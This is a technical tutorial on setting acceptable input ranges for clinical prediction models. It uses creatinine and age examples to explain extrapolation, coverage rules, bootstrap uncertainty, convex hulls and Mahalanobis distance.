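# Acceptable input ranges for clinical AI: setting them from training data and enforcing them with input checks

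## Why a clinical model needs limits on its inputs

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that takes facts about a patient and returns an estimate, usually the probability of an event such as death or kidney injury. Its developers derive it from the records of past patients, but it will accept almost any number, including values that none of those patients had. Input limits are a way to withhold the estimate when the records include too few similar patients.

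A hypothetical hospital has a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year from one blood test, serum creatinine. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that the kidneys clear, so a high level usually means poor kidney function. The developers fitted the model to 10,000 past inpatients with creatinine levels from 0.5 to 3.0 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). A man on dialysis comes in with a creatinine of 12 mg/dL, and the software returns a risk of 99.97%. His level is four times the highest in the training data, but the screen doesn't show this. Lu and Ishwaran (2026) describe this situation as normal in *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority*. They note that developers design most models to return predictions, and that a prediction can look routine even for a patient poorly represented in the training data.

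A predictor is a patient characteristic or measurement that a model takes as input, and this model's only predictor is creatinine. The 10,000 records are its training data. Coverage is how well those records represent a given value. Density measures coverage as the number of training patients near a point, relative to the size of the region counted. Suppose 9,000 of the patients had a creatinine between 0.5 and 1.5 mg/dL, which is a density of 900 patients per tenth of a mg/dL. If only 40 had a value between 2.6 and 3.0, the density there is 10 per tenth. At a creatinine of 12 mg/dL the density is zero, and a prediction there is an extrapolation, meaning that the input lies outside the region the training data cover. In *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling*, Kernbach and Staartjes (2020) compare extrapolating to applying the results of a drug trial to people whom the trial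 excluded. Their example is a brain-surgery model built on patients aged 30 to 90, which there is no reason to expect to work in children.

The usual measures of a model's quality, AUROC and calibration, summarise only the patients in the test, so they don't show how the model performs on patients unlike them. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the event gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not; 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. If a model is well calibrated, about one in five patients with a predicted risk of 20% will have the event.

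*Internal and External Validation of a Machine Learning Risk Score* (Churpek, Carey et al., 2020) tested a model for acute kidney injury on 495,971 admissions to six US hospitals. For injury severe enough to double the creatinine within 48 hours, the AUROC was 85% to 86%. It rose with creatinine at admission, reaching 89% in all three hospital systems for patients between 2.0 and 2.9 mg/dL. The study excluded everyone admitted with a creatinine of 3.0 or more, so it can't show whether this trend continues. The rule applied only to the first value, and a patient's creatinine could still rise past 3.0 later in the stay. The exclusion is reasonable for a study of new kidney injury, but a hospital that ran the model on every admission would be using it on patients the study did not test it on.

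### How three kinds of model behave beyond their data

What comes out for the man with a creatinine of 12 depends mostly on which kind of model the developers happened to choose.

The 99.97% came from a logistic regression, which draws a straight line through the log-odds of the event (the logarithm of the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving). With $c$ for creatinine and $p$ for the risk, suppose the fitted line is

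$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = c - 4.$$

At a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, the log-odds are −3 and the risk is 5%. Each additional mg/dL multiplies the odds by 2.7. The slope was estimated from patients with creatinine between 0.5 and 3.0, but the formula doesn't include that range, so the regression applies the same slope at 12 and gives log-odds of 8.

A decision tree, by contrast, cuts the predictor into regions and predicts, for everyone in a region, the event rate among the training patients there. If the last cut falls at 2.0 mg/dL and 18% of the training patients above it died, the tree predicts 18% at 2.5, at 12 and at any higher value. Random forests, which average many trees, have the same limitation. As *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) explains, each forest prediction is a weighted average of outcomes in the training data, so it can never leave the range of those outcomes. In simulations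 in *Progression* (2024) with test data well beyond the training range, a standard random forest did worst of the four methods in every scenario. The limitation comes from predicting a constant value in each region. In *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024), the trees supply the parameters of a forecasting formula instead of the forecast itself, and those forecasts do extend past the training range.

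Neural networks are the least predictable of the three. Most use a building block called a ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. The result is a function made of straight pieces joined at bends. Here are two tiny networks for the creatinine example. Both match the regression exactly up to 2.6 mg/dL and bend there, one down and one up:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = c - 4 - 2\max(0,\,c-2.6) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = c - 4 + \max(0,\,c-2.6).$$

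| Creatinine (mg/dL) | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Network bending down | Network bending up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| 2.5 | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 3.0 | 27% | 18% | 14% | 35% |
| 6.0 | 88% | 18% | 0.8% | 99.6% |
| 12.0 | 99.97% | 18% | 0.002% | over 99.999% |

All four models agree at 2.5, but at 12 one network predicts near-certain survival and the other near-certain death. The training data provide little basis for choosing between them, because only the 40 patients above 2.6 provide evidence about the bend. If those 40 are spread evenly, the downward network predicts about 7 deaths among them, the regression 9 and the upward network 11. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that size.

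The growing certainty is not a quirk of these two formulas. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved it for ReLU networks that classify inputs. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions and is a plain linear function within each. Start from almost any input and keep multiplying it by a larger number. Past some point it stays in a single region for good, and from there the gap between the scores of the classes grows in proportion to the distance. The formula that turns scores into probabilities then pushes one class towards 100%. The proof needs only that no two classes have identical slopes in that region, which would be a strange accident in a trained network. (Logistic regression is the simplest case, with one region and no bends.)

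A rule such as "withhold the prediction when the model is unsure" cannot catch inputs far from the training data, because the model's stated confidence is highest there. Hein and colleagues point out that rescaling the confidence afterwards doesn't catch them either. A different model design can avoid the high confidence. Hein and colleagues show that radial basis function networks, whose output depends on distance to stored training points, assign equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class to an ordinary network to absorb the probability there. The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without bound, which a limit on each input prevents. A loose limit can still allow high confidence, however. In the table, 6 mg/dL is already enough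 to produce 99.6% confidence.

It may be that none of the columns is right for the man on dialysis. *Survival in patients on hemodialysis* divided 1,830 dialysis patients into five groups by creatinine. Those at 11.4 mg/dL or above had about half the hazard of death of those between 8.0 and 9.6 (hazard ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.84). The effect appeared in men but not in women. These comparisons are among dialysis patients, so they do not give this man's risk, but they suggest that the upward slope, which is sensible for people with a creatinine below 3, can be in the wrong direction for people like him. One possible explanation is that creatinine reflects muscle as well as kidney function, so once dialysis has taken over from the kidneys, a high value may partly indicate a sturdier patient. A model cannot learn this pattern if its training data includes no dialysis patients.

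### Plausible, covered, intended

"Out of range" can mean several things, and creatinine separates them well.

The plausible range covers the values a living patient could have. A value outside it is probably a typing, unit or equipment error. For creatinine, this range is very wide. *Highest Recorded Serum Creatinine* (Persaud, Sandesara and colleagues, 2021) describes a 23-year-old man with a failing kidney transplant who arrived "in no distress" with a creatinine of 64.6 mg/dL. It reached 73.8 mg/dL before dialysis, and he later went home. The United States average is 1.14 mg/dL for men and 0.93 mg/dL for women. Persaud and colleagues know of no creatinine level that is incompatible with life. An upper plausible limit below 73.8 mg/dL would therefore reject a real measurement from this patient.

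The coverage range holds the values for which the training data contain enough patients. Developers decide how many patients are enough when they set the limits on each predictor. In the made-up hospital, a cautious developer might stop at 2.6 mg/dL, where the records thin out to 40 people. Values from there to 75 are possible in a living patient but nearly or wholly absent from the data, so a plausibility check cannot replace a coverage check. A plausibility check also misses some unit errors. Many laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre, which gives numbers 88.4 times larger than mg/dL. If someone types a healthy result of 60 in those units into a field that expects mg/dL, it passes the plausibility check, but the coverage check rejects it.

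The intended-use range is the range of values among the patients the maker says the model is for. Suppose the label reads "adult inpatients with a creatinine below 4.0 mg/dL". A value of 3.5 is then plausible and within the intended use but not covered by the training data, so the maker has promised more than the data support. If the maker instead meant the model only for patients below 2.0, a patient at 2.3 would be well covered but outside the intended use.

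The software enforces the acceptable range, which is the overlap of the plausible range, the coverage range and the intended-use range. If the plausible range is 0.1 to 75, the coverage range is 0.5 to 2.6 and the intended use is below 4.0, the acceptable range is 0.5 to 2.6, so coverage sets both limits. For other predictors, intended use can set a limit. For example, a model trained on adults of all ages may be meant only for people over 65, in which case intended use sets the lower age limit.

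### The applicability domain in chemistry

Chemists met this problem earlier with quantitative structure-activity relationships (QSARs), models that predict a property of a compound, such as its toxicity to fish, from its chemical structure. Regulators wanted to know when they could rely on one. In March 2002, a workshop held by two industry bodies in Setubal, Portugal, proposed six principles for judging such models, one of which was to define the "domain of applicability". Experts for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, then tried the principles on eleven case studies and reworded them (OECD, *Report from the Expert Group on (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationships*, 2004). The third of the five principles that member countries agreed on in November 2004 is "a defined domain of applicability" (OECD, *Principles for the Validation,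 for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models*, 2004).

The applicability domain is the region of inputs in which a model's predictions are considered reliable. Guidance from the OECD (2007) illustrates it with a model about as simple as the creatinine one, a straight line relating narcotic effect to molecular weight, fitted to five alcohols from ethanol to heptanol. Pentanol was not among the five, but its weight lies between two that were, so it is inside the domain. Methanol is lighter than all five and octanol is heavier, so both are outside. Extrapolating beyond the domain can fail. Among aldehydes, another chemical family, the mechanism of toxicity changes in molecules with more than ten carbon atoms, so the line that fits the smaller molecules does not fit the larger ones.

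The engineering paper *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues, 2020) argues that a model learned from data is valid only where training points are dense enough, unless its builders make strong assumptions about the shape of the function being learned.

In chemistry, assessment has since moved from models to individual predictions, which is closer to what a hospital needs. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) notes that even a valid model can give unacceptable predictions. For each prediction, it requires that the input be correct, the substance lie within the model's domain, the prediction be reliable and the outcome suit the regulatory purpose. The requirements on input, domain and purpose correspond roughly to the plausible, coverage and intended-use ranges, while reliability is rightly a separate requirement.

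### What a range can and cannot promise

A prediction can be wrong even when every input is within its acceptable range. A patient with a creatinine of 1.0 sits in the densest part of the made-up training data and gets a risk of 5%. If she has advanced cancer, the 5% is badly wrong, and no limit on creatinine could reveal the error. The OECD's 2007 guidance gives a similar warning about chemicals that fall within a model's domain but act by a mechanism the model does not capture. A patient can also pass the limit on each predictor but have a combination of values that is missing from the training data. Detecting such combinations requires separate methods. The relation between predictors and outcome can also change while the patients stay the same, for instance when a new treatment halves the death rate. Lu and Ishwaran note that a method that looks only at inputs cannot detect this change,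 because the inputs are no different.

A prediction can still be right when an input is outside the range. The straight line for alcohols may hold for methanol. In one problem in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, random forests did no better than linear regression at forecasting next year's corn yields from earlier years. Linear regression continues the slope beyond the data, which can be an advantage when the true relation is straight. An unusual value may also belong to a predictor that hardly affects the outcome. Lu and Ishwaran point out that the training data can then support the prediction well even though the patient looks unusual. The training data cannot show which of these cases applies. Finding out takes other knowledge, such as an understanding of the mechanism or a study of the patients in question.

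The OECD's 2007 guidance treats the boundary as a trade-off, with no absolute line between reliable and unreliable predictions. In the made-up hospital, a limit of 2.6 mg/dL excludes about 4 in every 1,000 patients like those in the records. Raising the limit to 3.0 mg/dL excludes none of them, but the predicted risk at the top of the range could then be 14% or 35%, depending on which network the developers happened to fit.

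## Setting the limits for each predictor

The simplest input check is a lower and an upper limit on each predictor. *Assessing Model Applicability*, a guide for clinical laboratories, describes these limits as the most basic way to define an applicability domain. Setting them takes five steps: gathering the records used to fit the model, removing impossible values, plotting each predictor, applying a rule to find where the data become too sparse, and asking clinicians to review the resulting limits.

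Setting these limits usually requires access to the training records. *External validation of multivariable prediction models* found that reports gave the ranges of continuous predictors for only 10 of 120 published models. Means and interquartile ranges don't show where the data end. A mean age of 65, with half the patients between 57 and 73, fits a dataset that stops at 80 about as well as one that runs to 100.

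### Preparing the records

Each predictor's limits should come from the records the developers used to fit the model, which are only part of the hospital's database. Patients the developers excluded, such as those with high creatinine in the study by Churpek and colleagues, don't add to coverage, and neither do records held back for testing.

Developers should set the limits from the values the hospital measured, before any imputation (filling in a missing value with an estimate). Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 patients have no recorded weight and the developers fill in 80 kg for all of them. A histogram of the weights would then show 3,000 extra patients at 80 kg.

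Trimming causes a similar problem at the edges. Here it means pulling extreme values in to a limit, for instance by entering everyone older than 93 as 93. Suppose the made-up hospital's 10,000 patients have normally distributed ages, with a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 12. About 89 of them are between 91 and 95. After trimming, about 151 appear to be, because everyone older has moved to 93. A developer who wanted 100 patients near the limit would wrongly conclude that 93 is well covered. (If trimming instead drops the extreme patients altogether, it is an exclusion, and they should not count.)

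The next step is to deal with impossible values, which are those outside the plausible range. An age of 999 is usually a code for "unknown", and a creatinine of 88 mg/dL is probably a unit error. Developers should correct such values from the source if they can and otherwise treat them as missing. They should also refit the model, since the errors were in its training data too. In *Guidelines and quality criteria for artificial intelligence-based prediction models in healthcare*, De Hond, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2022) reviewed 72 guidance documents and found a consistent demand that developers describe any such processing in detail, as well as advice in some documents to do it with domain experts.

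The plot can be a plain histogram of each predictor, with a second one below it for the patients who had the event. It shows features that summary numbers don't, such as a gap in the middle of the range or a spike at the highest value the laboratory's instrument can measure. *Assessing Model Applicability* mentions the instrument's linearity limit, beyond which readings stop rising in proportion to the concentration, as a natural boundary.

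### Three rules and one age distribution

The minimum-to-maximum rule accepts any value between the lowest and the highest in the training data. A percentile rule excludes a fixed share of the training patients' values at each end, such as the lowest 1% and the highest 1%. A count rule accepts a value only if enough training patients have values near it, so it needs definitions of "near" and "enough".

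One way to define "enough" is to start from the error that clinicians would tolerate. Suppose a proportion $p$ of the patients near some age die within a year. An estimate of $p$ from $n$ patients has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. Setting that distance equal to a tolerated margin $d$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{d}\right)^2 p(1-p).$$

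For a 10% event rate and a margin of 5 percentage points, $n$ is 1,536.64 × 0.09, or 138.3, so 139 patients are needed. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020) give the same figure in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, along with 246 patients for a 20% event rate and 385 for 50%. *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (2026) applies the formula as one of three sample-size criteria. Both papers use it to set the size of the whole dataset, so that developers know the overall event rate. Applying it to the patients near one value illustrates how to reason about a limit, but neither paper proposes this use.

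For age, "near" means within two years either way, a four-year window. With 10,000 patients, the window around age 90 holds about 154 and the window around 91 about 129, so the upper limit is 90. The 99th percentile is 93. The expected maximum of 111 is an artefact of the normal curve, since a real dataset would rarely include anyone past 105. The table shows how the three limits change with the number of hospital records.

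| Training patients | Expected maximum | 99th percentile | Highest age with 139 patients within 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 104 | 93 | none |
| 10,000 | 111 | 93 | 90 |
| 100,000 | 118 | 93 | 101 |

The maximum depends only on the oldest patient and rises slowly as the dataset grows. With 10,000 records, the window around 111 holds about one patient. The 99th percentile hardly moves because it fixes the share of patients beyond the limit, not their number. With 100,000 records, it excludes 1,000 people over 93, many of whom the data cover well. With 1,000 records, it is still 93, although only about nine patients are within two years of that age. Only the count rule responds to the amount of evidence near the limit. With 1,000 records, it rejects every age because even the window around 65 holds only about 132 patients.

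That last result looks absurd, and a developer who got it would probably loosen the rule. The new limit depends heavily on how they do so. With 10,000 patients, a two-year window gives a limit of 86 and a ten-year window a limit just short of 96. The wider window gives a higher limit because it counts younger people. Of the 138 patients between 91 and 101, about two-thirds are 95 or younger. So the window should be no wider than the age range over which clinicians expect the risk to stay roughly the same. The formula should also use the event rate near the limit, not the overall rate. If 30% of the very old die within the year, the formula requires 323 patients and the limit drops from 90 to 85.

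Published thresholds are lower, but none of those described here comes from a study of input limits for clinical models. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) treats a group as covered if the dataset has enough records of it. The paper leaves the number to the user but suggests about 30, a statistical rule of thumb, and cites advice from survey research to have 20 to 50 per minor subgroup. In the age example, requiring 30 patients per window moves the limit to 98. An event rate of 10% estimated from 30 patients has a margin of about 11 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from near zero to 21%. According to R Documentation's *Distribution Summaries for Predictor Variables*, a widely used regression package by default displays each predictor from its 10th smallest to its 10th largest value, or from the 5th to the 95th percentile if there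 are fewer than 200 patients. That gives an upper limit of about 102 in this example, but the default is meant for drawing graphs.

### What the minimum and maximum guarantee

The minimum-to-maximum rule does have a theorem behind it. In the 1940s the statistician Samuel Wilks worked out how much of a population lies between the lowest and highest values in a random sample. Replace each patient's age by the share of the population that is younger. Whatever the shape of the age distribution, these shares behave like random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that the lowest and highest of $n$ such numbers are less than $\beta$ apart is

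$$n\beta^{\,n-1} - (n-1)\beta^{\,n}.$$

With 93 records and $\beta$ = 0.95 this is 0.830 − 0.780, or 5%. So the range of 93 records covers at least 95% of the population with 95% confidence. Covering 99% with the same confidence takes 473 records.

These numbers are small, but a few hundred patients may not be enough to set limits for every predictor. The theorem only covers how many future patients will fall inside the range, not how densely the sample fills it. It would hold equally well if nearly all of the 93 patients were between 60 and 70 and one was 95. In the age example, 93 records would typically reach an age of about 95, and usually only the patient who set that limit would be within two years of it. The theorem works for every shape of distribution because it uses only the order of the values, while density depends on the distances between them. It also assumes that future patients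 come from the same population as the sample, which may not be true at a new hospital.

In *Predictive modeling of significance thresholding in activation likelihood estimation meta-analysis*, Frahm, Patil and colleagues (2025) adopted minimum-to-maximum limits after their tool failed on an input outside its training range. The tool is research software for scientists who pool brain-imaging experiments to find where activity consistently occurs. It instantly predicts a statistical significance threshold that normally takes hours of simulation to compute. Frahm and colleagues trained three models, one for each way of defining the threshold, on 68,100 simulated datasets and tested them on 11 real ones.

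One real dataset, on dementia, included experiments with 634 and 175 foci (points of peak activity), while no experiment in the training data had more than 150. Two of the three models made by far their largest errors on this dataset. Without it, the share of variation explained rose from 98.5% to 99.6% for one model and from 88.2% to 95.1% for the other. The third model predicted the dataset's threshold very well, possibly because it relied almost entirely on the total number of foci in a dataset, which can be ordinary even if one experiment is extreme.

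Frahm and colleagues then built the training range into the software. It accepts datasets of 10 to 150 experiments, with at most 300 subjects and 150 foci per experiment. For anything else, it shows a warning and runs the full simulation. Few hospitals would have such a fallback for a risk prediction. Because Frahm and colleagues had simulated the training data themselves, they knew its range exactly, but the data may still be sparse near the limits. Only 2,800 of the 68,100 simulated datasets, about 4%, came from the batch designed to reach those extremes. The failure at 634 foci is good evidence against trusting the models far above 150, but it doesn't show that they work at 140.

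### Borrowed strength and uncertainty intervals

The count rule treats each window as if the patients outside it had nothing to contribute. A fitted model does use them. If risk rises steadily with age, then patients of 70 and 80 help to fix the slope, and the slope helps to predict the risk at 90. For a straight line fitted to $n$ patients, the standard error of the predicted average at age $x$ is

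$$\text{SE}(x) = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of outcomes around the line and $\bar{x}$ is the mean age. The first term is the uncertainty about the height of the line at its centre. The second is the uncertainty about the slope: a small error in the slope does no harm at the mean and more and more harm further away. In the age example, the standard error at 90 is 2.3 times what it is at 65. At 111 it is 4 times.

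In *Effective sample size*, Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023) convert a prediction's standard error into a number of patients. This effective sample size is the number of identical patients whose average outcome would be as certain as the prediction. For a straight line in one predictor, their formula simplifies to $n/(1+z^2)$, where $z$ is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. The formula gives 1,873 patients at age 90, although only 154 are within two years of that age, and 637 at age 111, although only one is close to that age.

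Both figures are correct if the line is straight. If risk climbs more steeply after 95, the effective sample size of 637 at age 111 is misleading, because almost all the information comes from people decades younger. Developers seldom check whether the relation is curved. *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression* reviewed 118 studies, and only 18 addressed the possibility. A large effective sample size with a small local count shows that the prediction depends on the assumed shape, so developers need a reason to believe in that shape before they extend the limit.

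In logistic regression, the standard error grows with distance on the log-odds scale, but converting log-odds to risk compresses differences near 0% and 100%, so a predicted risk can look precise even where data are thin. The man on dialysis from the creatinine example has log-odds of 8 and a risk of 99.97%. Even if his log-odds were uncertain by 2 either way, the interval for his risk would run only from 99.8% to just under 100%. Thomassen and colleagues found the same effect in a sample of 1,214 heart-attack patients. The youngest had such low predicted risks that some of their effective sample sizes exceeded 1,214. Anyone who uses standard errors to look for thin coverage should plot them on the log-odds scale.

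More complicated models have no such formula, but bootstrapping works for nearly all of them. Riley and Collins (2022) describe the method in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*. Model developers draw a random sample from the training patients, of the same size as the original and with replacement, so some patients appear several times and others not at all. They repeat the entire model-building process on that sample, then use the new model to predict the risk of every original patient. After at least 200 rounds of this, the middle 95% of a patient's predictions is an uncertainty interval for that patient's risk.

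*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, BMJ, 2025) recommends that developers quantify the uncertainty of every model's risk estimates. The article compares two models of death after a heart attack, one built from 40,830 patients and the other from 500. For one person, the model built from 500 patients predicted a risk of 24%, with an interval from 8% to 58%. Doctors might send a patient home at the low end of that range and treat them urgently at the high end. The article notes that intervals are wider for people who are poorly represented in the training data. To set limits for age, a developer can run the bootstrap models on invented patients who differ only in age and see where the interval starts to widen.

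A wide bootstrap interval is good evidence that there are few training data near a value, but a narrow interval is only weak evidence that there are enough. A decision tree's prediction stops changing with creatinine above the last cut, so its interval at 12 mg/dL will be about as narrow as at 3 mg/dL. Bootstrapping also repeats only one way of building the model, so the interval omits uncertainty from other modelling choices. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) trained 59,400 ovarian cancer models that varied in sample size, modelling choices, measurement procedures and population. Larger samples considerably reduced sampling uncertainty, but the uncertainty from the other sources remained large, even for models that performed well in the population overall.

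### Gaps, rare categories and subgroups

A single pair of limits works only if the training data cover the values between them. Suppose the made-up hospital's inpatients all have creatinine values below 3 mg/dL, and it adds records from its dialysis unit, where most values are between 6 and 14. The minimum and maximum are now 0.5 and 14, so a patient at 4.5 passes even though the training data contain almost no patients with similar values. Percentile limits would also let her pass. The count rule finds the gap if the developer applies it along the whole range, not just at the ends. The acceptable range then becomes two intervals. But rounding can create false gaps. If nurses record blood pressure to the nearest 10, a window from 123 to 127 will be empty, so the window has to be wider than the rounding interval.

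A model has less data to draw on for a rare category than for a rare numeric value, because categories have no nearby values. In the sample that Thomassen and colleagues used, 28 of the 1,214 heart-attack patients arrived in shock. With age and shock as the predictors in a linear model, the effective sample size for those patients was between 25 and 28. Dropping shock from the model would greatly increase the effective sample size, but shock is a strong predictor of death, so the predictions would be more certain but less accurate. Merging rare categories involves a similar trade-off. A merged category called "other" covers only the conditions that were in it during training, and a new condition should not pass the input check just because the software files it there. The software should reject any category that had no training patients, because the model has no data for estimating its effect.

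Even when there are enough patients near a value, there may be too few events. Near an age where the risk is 10%, 139 patients include about 14 deaths. If the risk is 1%, the formula requires only 16 patients, and there is an 85% chance that none of them dies. Seeing no deaths among 16 people is compatible with a risk as high as 17%. The formula requires so few patients because its margin of 5 percentage points is far too wide for a risk of 1%. With a margin of half a point, it requires 1,522 patients, who would include about 15 deaths. For a rare outcome, it is therefore safer to set a minimum number of events near each value as well as a minimum number of patients. The same applies within categories. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2019) warn in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model* that categories with few events can substantially raise the total number of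 patients a study needs.

Limits may have to differ between groups. Suppose that 8,000 of the 10,000 patients are men and 2,000 are women, with the same age distribution. Requiring 139 patients of the same sex within two years of a given age sets the upper limit at 89 for men and 78 for women. The combined limit is 90, but only about 31 of the 154 patients near that age are women. If the model assumes that age affects both sexes alike, it also uses data from men to estimate the effect of age in women, so the limit for women can be higher than 78 if clinicians find that assumption reasonable. If the model fits a separate age effect for women, the data from men don't contribute to that estimate, and the limit for women should be 78.

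Bootstrap intervals can help settle such cases. Riley and Collins fitted a model to 752 heart-attack patients and compared its stability for women and men. Predicted risks differed from the bootstrap predictions by an average of 2.7 percentage points for women and 1.7 for men. They judged the difference small and partly a result of the women's higher predicted risks, since higher risks tend to be less stable. The 2025 article by Riley and colleagues cites a model for cancer patients starting chemotherapy whose predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups.

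### Clinical review

Clinicians review the limits last because they need to see each predictor's histogram, its proposed limits, and the number of patients and events near each limit. They can say whether a four-year window is reasonable or whether risk changes too fast for it. They can recognise that an isolated cluster of high creatinine values comes from a dialysis unit, whose patients may need a separate model. They can also compare the proposed limits with those that published risk calculators enforce. Asudeh and colleagues also ask domain experts to mark the groups that can safely stay uncovered because such people are rare or don't exist.

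Clinicians should be free to tighten a limit on judgement alone, because they may know of a boundary that the patient counts don't show. For example, if the hospital sends everyone over 85 to a separate geriatric ward with different treatments, the model may need a limit at 85 even though the window around that age holds more than 300 patients. Loosening a limit requires outside evidence, because confidence in the model doesn't make up for missing training data. Clinicians will often want to loosen limits anyway, since each one excludes some patients and the total share excluded grows with the number of predictors.

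## Finding combinations of values that the training data do not cover

A patient can be within the limits on every predictor and still be unlike anyone in the training data. Suppose the made-up hospital adds two blood tests to its model: sodium, with a mean of 140 mmol/L and a standard deviation of 3, and chloride, with a mean of 103 and a standard deviation of 4. The two tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8 among the 10,000 training patients. One new patient has a sodium of 146 and a chloride of 111, both two standard deviations above the mean. Another has the same sodium but a chloride of 95, two standard deviations below the mean. In standardised units (standard deviations from the mean), these patients are at (2, 2) and (2, −2).

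Limits at the 1st and 99th percentiles would accept both patients, because those limits are 2.3 standard deviations from the mean. If the two tests follow a normal distribution, we would expect about 260 training patients within half a standard deviation of (2, 2) on both tests, and practically none near (2, −2).

Joint coverage is how well the training data represent a combination of values. The simplest way to measure it is to divide each predictor into bins and count the patients in each combination of bins, or cell, but the number of patients needed grows quickly with the number of predictors. For two predictors with 10 bins each, 10,000 patients give an average of 100 per cell. With five predictors there are 100,000 cells, so at least 90% of them are empty. Putting 139 patients in every cell would take at least 13.9 million records. *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme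 Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2009) makes the same calculation for 10 variables, where even one observation per cell takes 10 billion observations.

When most cells are empty, an empty cell is no reason to reject a patient. Other methods replace cells with assumptions about the shape of the data or about which patients are similar. Most produce a novelty score, which measures how much an input differs from the training data, and the software treats a patient as not covered if the score is above a cut-off.

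### The convex hull

The convex hull extends the minimum-to-maximum rule to several predictors. For two predictors, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the training patients on a plot. A new patient $x$ is inside the hull if some weighted average of the training patients $x_1,\dots,x_n$ matches $x$ exactly:

$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i x_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i=1.$$

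The hull of 10,000 patients with 10 predictors could have on the order of 10²⁰ faces, which is far too many to list. King and Zeng (2006) showed in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* that listing them is unnecessary. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can determine in seconds whether a new patient's values are a weighted average of the training patients' values, and therefore lie within the hull.

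The examples come from political science. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 is inside the hull of the data, but Canada as an autocracy in 1996 is outside it, because no autocracy in the data resembles Canada in other respects.

King and Zeng also proved that the maximum disagreement between two models grows with distance from the data. If two models agree at the centre of the data and their slopes never exceed $L_1$ and $L_2$, their predictions at a distance $r$ from the centre can differ by at most $(L_1+L_2)\,r$. Their predictions must therefore be close near the centre, and may still agree far from it.

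The hull can contain large empty areas. When the hospital's data combine inpatients with dialysis patients, someone with a creatinine of 4.5 mg/dL is inside the hull even though almost nobody in the data has a similar value. A single bad record can also stretch the hull over an empty corner, so King and Zeng assume that analysts have already removed outliers. Schweidtmann and colleagues test for holes and separate clusters before they use a hull. Their software draws a ball around each training point and gradually enlarges the balls. A hole that persists over a wide range of ball sizes is probably a real feature of the data.

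With many predictors, almost every new patient falls outside the convex hull of the training data. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) tested whether new images fell inside the hull of training sets of at least 50,000 images, with each image reduced to a few numbers. With 10 numbers per image, 81% to 95% of the test images were inside the hull; with 20, 12% to 52% were; and with 30, 0% to 22% were. They also cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, a new point is almost certain to fall outside the hull as $d$ grows, unless there are more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ training points. For 100 predictors, that is about 11 trillion points.

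Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull is a poor guide to accuracy, since image models perform well there. King and Zeng, replying in 2009 to critics who found the hull too conservative, argued that its strictness reflects a real shortage of data. In their simulations, the distance to the nearest match grew with the number of variables. Both claims can be true, but an input check that rejects nearly every patient is still useless. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes one remedy, enlarging the hull by a margin.

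### Distance from the centre

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a patient is from the average patient, allowing for correlations. R Documentation's *Mahalanobis Distance* gives its square as

$$D^2=(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ holds the training means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each predictor varies and how the predictors vary together. For two standardised predictors $a$ and $b$ with correlation $r$, this becomes

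$$D^2=\frac{a^2-2rab+b^2}{1-r^2}.$$

With $r$ = 0.8, the patient at (2, 2) has a squared distance of (8 − 6.4)/0.36, or 4.4, and the patient at (2, −2) has a squared distance of (8 + 6.4)/0.36, or 40. If the correlation were zero, both squared distances would be 8. For two normally distributed predictors, 99.9% of patients have a squared distance below 13.8, so a limit of 13.8 accepts the first patient and rejects the second. About 11% of patients have a larger squared distance than the first patient, and about one in 485 million have a larger squared distance than the second.

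Real laboratory values are seldom normally distributed, so *Assessing Model Applicability* sets the limit at the 99.9th percentile of the training patients' own distances instead of assuming a normal distribution. The method is sound, but the tutorial's code contains an error. It passes R's function an uninverted covariance matrix but marks it as already inverted, so the function skips the inversion. In the sodium example, this mistake would give 14.4 for (2, 2) and 1.6 for (2, −2), and would put the limit at about 35. The software would therefore accept both patients and score the unusual one, (2, −2), as more typical.

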